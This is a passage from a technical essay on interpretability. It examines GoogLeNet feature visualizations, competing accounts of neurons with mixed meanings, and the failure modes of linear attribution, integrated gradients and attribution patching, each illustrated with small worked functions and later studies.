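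If the dictionary shows a cat's face for such a neuron and the photograph contains a car, the user would get the wrong explanation even if the attribution were accurate. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggested showing several different pictures for each neuron, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons that separate the meanings. It also argued that a detector can be useful to think about even if it sometimes misfires. Activation grids and neuron groups should have less of this problem, because the other channels in the vector help determine whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

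Feature visualization can also fail if someone tampers with the network. Researchers have added a "fooling circuit" that changes a network's feature visualizations to arbitrary images while keeping its ImageNet accuracy. This works because a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine its behaviour on the unnatural images that optimization produces. The same researchers proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only an extremely small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Nobody tampered with GoogLeNet, so its visualizations may well be accurate, but each one needs checking against real photographs before anyone relies on it.

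The usual explanation for neurons with mixed meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of neurons when it needs more features than it has neurons. To recover the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a longer list of learned features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this technique to GoogLeNet's early layers. It split some neurons with mixed meanings into cleaner features and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set known from individual neurons. A semantic dictionary based on neurons alone would not include those detectors.

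In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition is the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in GoogLeNet's later layers. Cammarata had helped establish that explanation in earlier work with Olah. The essay's working hypothesis is that architectural problems made the neurons confusing and weak visualization tools made them look worse. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

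Cammarata also has a new account of the cat-and-car neuron, described in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. On this account, the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, the fronts of cars, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flames and water jets are the most persuasive examples, because we wouldn't expect a detector for cats and cars to respond to them.

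If this is right, the neuron had one stable meaning and its picture was misleading. Optimization added whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains so many animals, and these additions activated the neuron more but hid what it was detecting. That would support the assumption that neurons have consistent meanings but weaken the assumption that the 2017 recipe shows them. Better pictures of the same neurons could then fix a semantic dictionary.

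雷峰网 reports that Cammarata also cut mixed3b from 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, to test what happens when a layer has too few channels. All ten neurons were readable, although superposition would predict jumbled ones. Each responded to a broader range of features, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata also found that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the cleaner features reported in 2024. Mixed3b is an early layer that detects textures and curves, so the experiment is weaker evidence about mixed4d, where the concepts are more complex.

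These results rely heavily on Cammarata's own judgement of what counts as readable. 雷峰网 reports that the new tools made more than 99 percent of last-layer neurons readable in modern designs such as ConvNeXt. Yet ConvNeXt did worse than GoogLeNet in the prediction test by Zimmermann and colleagues. The two measures are different, and a similar test with Cammarata's pictures would show whether they help people predict what a neuron does.

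Published criticism of the essay has mostly concerned its broader claims about AI models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes no critic who disputes the V-shape account, but it reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The answer would affect the displays in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" differently, because a semantic dictionary treats neurons one at a time, while activation grids and neuron groups are built from combinations.

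## Where linear attribution can mislead

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues doubted that any attribution method was quite right and acknowledged that recent work had found many of them unreliable. They also raised the possibility that the whole idea of attribution is flawed, because an output can come from an interaction between inputs, and then there may be no correct way to divide the credit. They held that a better method could replace theirs, which is reasonable for an article about interfaces, but anyone using the displays to learn about a network still needs to know when the numbers are wrong.

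### Three small functions

Functions of one or two inputs are enough to show the main failures. Two of the functions below include the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which GoogLeNet uses to replace negative outputs with zero. The last column gives the result of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual inputs and then multiplies that average by the inputs.

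| Function | Inputs | Rise in output from zero inputs | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xy | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 | 1 for x, 1 for y | 1/2 for x, 1/2 for y |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | x = 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For the function xy at x = y = 1, the gradient with respect to x is y, so linear attribution gives x a value of 1, and likewise for y. These add up to 2, although the output is 1. If we instead start from zero and switch on x first, the output stays at zero until we switch on y, so y gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives it all to x, and raising both together along a straight line gives each one half. The attribution therefore depends on the path from zero to the input, and Olah and colleagues suggested that an interface could show users how strongly this path dependence affects an attribution.

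Setting x to zero lowers the output by 1, which matches x's attribution of 1, and the same is true of y. Linear attribution correctly estimates how much the output would drop without one input, and it fails only if a user treats the values as shares of the output. For example, if a network needed both an ear and a snout to recognize a dog, the positions of the ear and the snout could each have an attribution close to the whole logit.

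The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so linear attribution gives x no credit, even though x produced the entire rise. This problem, called saturation, could hide the contribution of a detector that fired well above the level where the later layers' response flattens.

ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero until x exceeds 1. At x = 3, the output is 2 and the gradient is 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives an attribution of 3. This exceeds the output by 1 because it omits the bias, the constant that a layer adds to its weighted sum. Here the bias is −1, and multiplying it by its own gradient gives −1, bringing the total to 2.

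Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, gives the same accounting for a whole ReLU network. For the spatial attributions $A_c^{(l)}$ of any layer $l$,

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} A_c^{(l)}(x,y) + \sum_{l' > l} \sum_n b_n^{(l')} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_n^{(l')}}$$

The second term sums the contributions of all biases $b_n$ in later layers. The equation requires the exact gradient, so it no longer holds with the article's correction for max pooling. It also doesn't correct for saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the equation holds, but the contribution of x is 0 and that of the leading constant is 1.

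Biases probably matter little in GoogLeNet. Grabska-Barwińska set them to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers distributed with Lucid, the software library behind the 2018 article. Most of the modern networks stopped working, but GoogLeNet's accuracy fell by at most 1 percent. This evidence is indirect because the logits can change without changing the top class.

In ResNet-50, by contrast, the attributions in many layers added up to negative numbers for a photograph of a gazelle, even though the logit was 18.3. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually removed the biases and retrained the network, so that every layer's attributions added up to the logit. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best heatmaps did not improve. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that attributions do not need to add up to the output to be useful for interpretation.

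### The authors' defence

Olah and colleagues believed, for two reasons, that path dependence was not a dominating concern for their interfaces. They considered attribution between adjacent layers reliable because those layers are related in a simple, "essentially linear" way. For layers further apart, they had found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution to the pixels.

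The claim about adjacent layers is too strong, because a convolution is linear but the ReLU after it is not. For example, a single convolution followed by a ReLU can compute ReLU(x + y − 1). When x and y are both 1, either input alone gives an output of 0, so whichever is added last gets all the credit, as with xy. Attribution would be exact only if the target were the weighted sum before the ReLU.

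An Inception module is also more than one layer deep. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, the 3×3 and 5×5 filters come after a 1×1 convolution with its own ReLU, so part of the signal passes through two ReLUs within one module. Between mixed4d and mixed5a there are two modules and a max-pooling layer. The mapping still stays linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the same input remains the largest in each pooling window. Fewer layers mean fewer chances for these changes, so the intuition in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" is sensible, but the paper does not report how often they happen in GoogLeNet.

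"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" based its claim about more distant layers on experience, without giving measurements or defining "consistent". Later researchers compared attribution across layers, but on other networks.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested attribution methods on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. They arranged photographs of four different classes in a 2×2 grid, using only photographs the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. For each class, they measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 25 percent. They computed 2,000 attributions per method.

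Activation times gradient did poorly at the pixels and a middle layer, but very well at the last convolutional layer, where it was comparable to Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients followed the same pattern. Rao and colleagues blamed noisy gradients for the poor results. Blurring the maps helped both methods greatly on VGG11. On ResNet18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not activation times gradient. It also didn't help activation times gradient on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. GoogLeNet, like the original VGG11, has no batch normalization, so these results give some support to the article's decision to smooth its maps.

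An attribution can score low on this test and still be right. The network sees the whole grid, so a dog in one corner may raise the score for a different breed in another. Rao and colleagues therefore also cut connections so that only one photograph could affect each class score. Activation times gradient then scored nearly perfectly at every layer, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. This stricter test detects credit given to places that cannot affect the class score, but it does not check how the method divides credit within the right photograph.

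Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, came closer to testing whether the values are right. They factorized ResNet50's activations into concepts, much as the 2018 article did with neuron groups, and compared eight ways of estimating each concept's importance across ten ImageNet classes and four blocks of the network. In one test, they removed concepts in order of estimated importance to see how quickly the class score fell. In a second they added concepts back, and in a third they compared the estimates with the effects of removing random sets of concepts.

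By all three measures, the eight methods were on average more faithful at layers closer to the output. Fel and colleagues also proved that activation times gradient gets the best possible scores at the penultimate layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Integrated gradients and two methods based on removing concepts do equally well there. *ConSim* (2025), a study of how to evaluate concept-based explanations, uses activation times gradient at that layer for this reason.

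Both comparisons fit what Olah and colleagues had experienced. However, the formula's accuracy must improve somewhat in layers closer to the output, because less of the network remains to be approximated, and the formula is exact at the last layer. Three modules still follow mixed4d. Neither group tested GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues tested concepts rather than positions, so the accuracy of the article's spatial maps at mixed4d remains unmeasured.

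### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

If a better method can replace linear attribution, integrated gradients is an obvious candidate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had published it in 2017, and Qiqi Yan was one of the reviewers of the 2018 article. They designed it for a network's inputs, but it also works on a hidden layer. With $a$ for all activations in the layer, the attribution of one activation is

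$$a_{xyk} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\alpha a)}{\partial a_{xyk}} \, d\alpha$$

Here $S_c(\alpha a)$ is the logit after multiplying every activation in the layer by $\alpha$. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual logit and the logit with the whole layer set to zero. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, used integrated gradients on a hidden layer of a network trained to play a video game.

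Integrated gradients takes several gradient computations instead of one, and it still requires a choice of path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions for hidden layers. One scales the hidden activations directly. The other two change the network's input gradually, which moves the hidden activations, usually along a curve. These versions can give different results, so the attribution still depends on a path chosen by convention.

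Switching methods might change GoogLeNet's maps less than the small functions suggest. In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the activations in a layer halves the logit, and the gradient stays the same as the activations shrink to zero, so integrated gradients gives exactly the same values as activation times gradient. GoogLeNet has biases, which matter more as the activations shrink, but the network works almost as well without them.

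### Checking estimates against real interventions

Researchers can also check an attribution directly by changing the activation and running the rest of the network again. In language models, they do this with activation patching, which means running the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copying an activation from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes. Each copied activation needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

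Attribution patching estimates the same effect with a gradient. If $a$ is the present activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the measured output, the estimated change is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

With $a' = 0$, this is the 2018 formula with the sign reversed. Nanda describes the method in *Attribution Patching*, and says it came out of a project at Anthropic in early 2022. He cites the 2018 article as notable earlier work in the same spirit and credits Olah with suggesting gradient-based approximations. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, he estimated that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position.

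On GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between words. They were bad for the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far at one word. Nanda also expects the method to be less reliable the farther the activation is from the measured output. Spatial attribution resembles the residual-stream case because it estimates the effect of removing all 528 channels at once. The comparison is imperfect, since Nanda partly blames LayerNorm, a rescaling step that GoogLeNet does not use.

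Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching on language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two ways it misses important components. One is saturation, when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one word, so the gradient is close to zero. The other is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later components. Its true effect is 1, but overestimating the 9 by 10 percent gives an estimate of 0.1.

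Kramár and colleagues reduced these errors by recomputing the attention weights exactly and by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Even without these changes, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other methods they tried. They recommend using it to shortlist components and then checking those with real interventions. This check exposes exaggerated estimates but not missed components, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on what the shortlist could have missed.

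In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. On one GPT-2 task, an attention head ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by the estimate. The estimates still identified 19 of the 20 most important heads on that task, so they were much better for making a shortlist than for comparing individual values.

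The 69 percent error may overstate the error caused by the linear approximation. It comes from a factual-recall task on which integrated gradients with ten steps had an error of 64 percent. With enough steps, integrated gradients should give the exact effect of replacing a single component, so something else may be contributing to the error.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the way the later network responds, not to the activation function of the component itself. They correct for this with a second-order term,

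$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. For xy at (1, 1), the linear estimate predicts that setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 2. The correction adds 1 back, which gives the true loss of 1. Applied in five steps, it lowered the error on one task from 20 to 4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

This correction would not help with GoogLeNet's later layers. ReLUs and max pooling are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of a logit are zero except where the linear pieces meet.

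Such shortcuts are hardly necessary for GoogLeNet, though. Kramár and colleagues worked with models in which a single long prompt can involve billions of neuron activations. Mixed4d has only 196 positions, so measuring how zeroing each one affects all 1,000 logits takes 196 runs of the remaining layers. Olah and colleagues could have shown these measured effects, or at least reported how much their estimates differed from them.

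Measuring effects by removing parts of the network can also mislead. Setting every channel at a position to zero may create activations unlike anything the network encountered in training. Interactions between components also remain a problem. Nanda points out that if either of two components is enough to produce an output, removing just one changes nothing, even though removing both would eliminate the output.

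### Attribution graphs and neuron circuits

Another approach is to make the network more linear before computing attributions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with Anthropic's attribution graphs. The method replaces parts of the model with learned features and holds attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for one prompt, so the direct effect of one feature on the input to another is linear. This makes something close to the 2018 claim about adjacent layers true by construction, but the replacement only approximates the original model, and the part it fails to reproduce has no interpretation.

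Arora and colleagues apply a similar calculation to the model's own neurons, so they don't need learned features. They multiply each neuron's activation by a gradient, as in the 2018 formula, but change how the gradient passes through the model. They again treat attention weights and rescaling factors as constants. The activation function in their main model is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and they hold $\sigma(x)$ constant too. The gradient then uses $\sigma(x)$, the function's average slope between 0 and $x$, instead of its slope at $x$.

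The model also multiplies pairs of signals, which creates the problem with xy. Activation times gradient would double the total attribution at every such multiplication. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient there, which gives x and y one half each at (1, 1), as integrated gradients does. On GoogLeNet's later layers, their rule would reduce to activation times the ordinary gradient, because those layers have no such multiplications and a ReLU's average slope between zero and its input equals its slope at that input.

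They tested the rule on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They kept the neurons with the highest attributions, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. The rule outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. For connections between neurons, keeping 10 percent of the candidates preserved more than 80 percent of the preference.

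These tests ran on the original model, so they did not assume that the linear version was accurate. But they did not validate each attribution separately, because a set of neurons can work well together even if some of their individual attributions are wrong.

Arora and colleagues also changed the activations of smaller groups to see whether each had the expected effect. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing a "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that matched their supposed role. The sixth, for the general concept of a state, did not change it.
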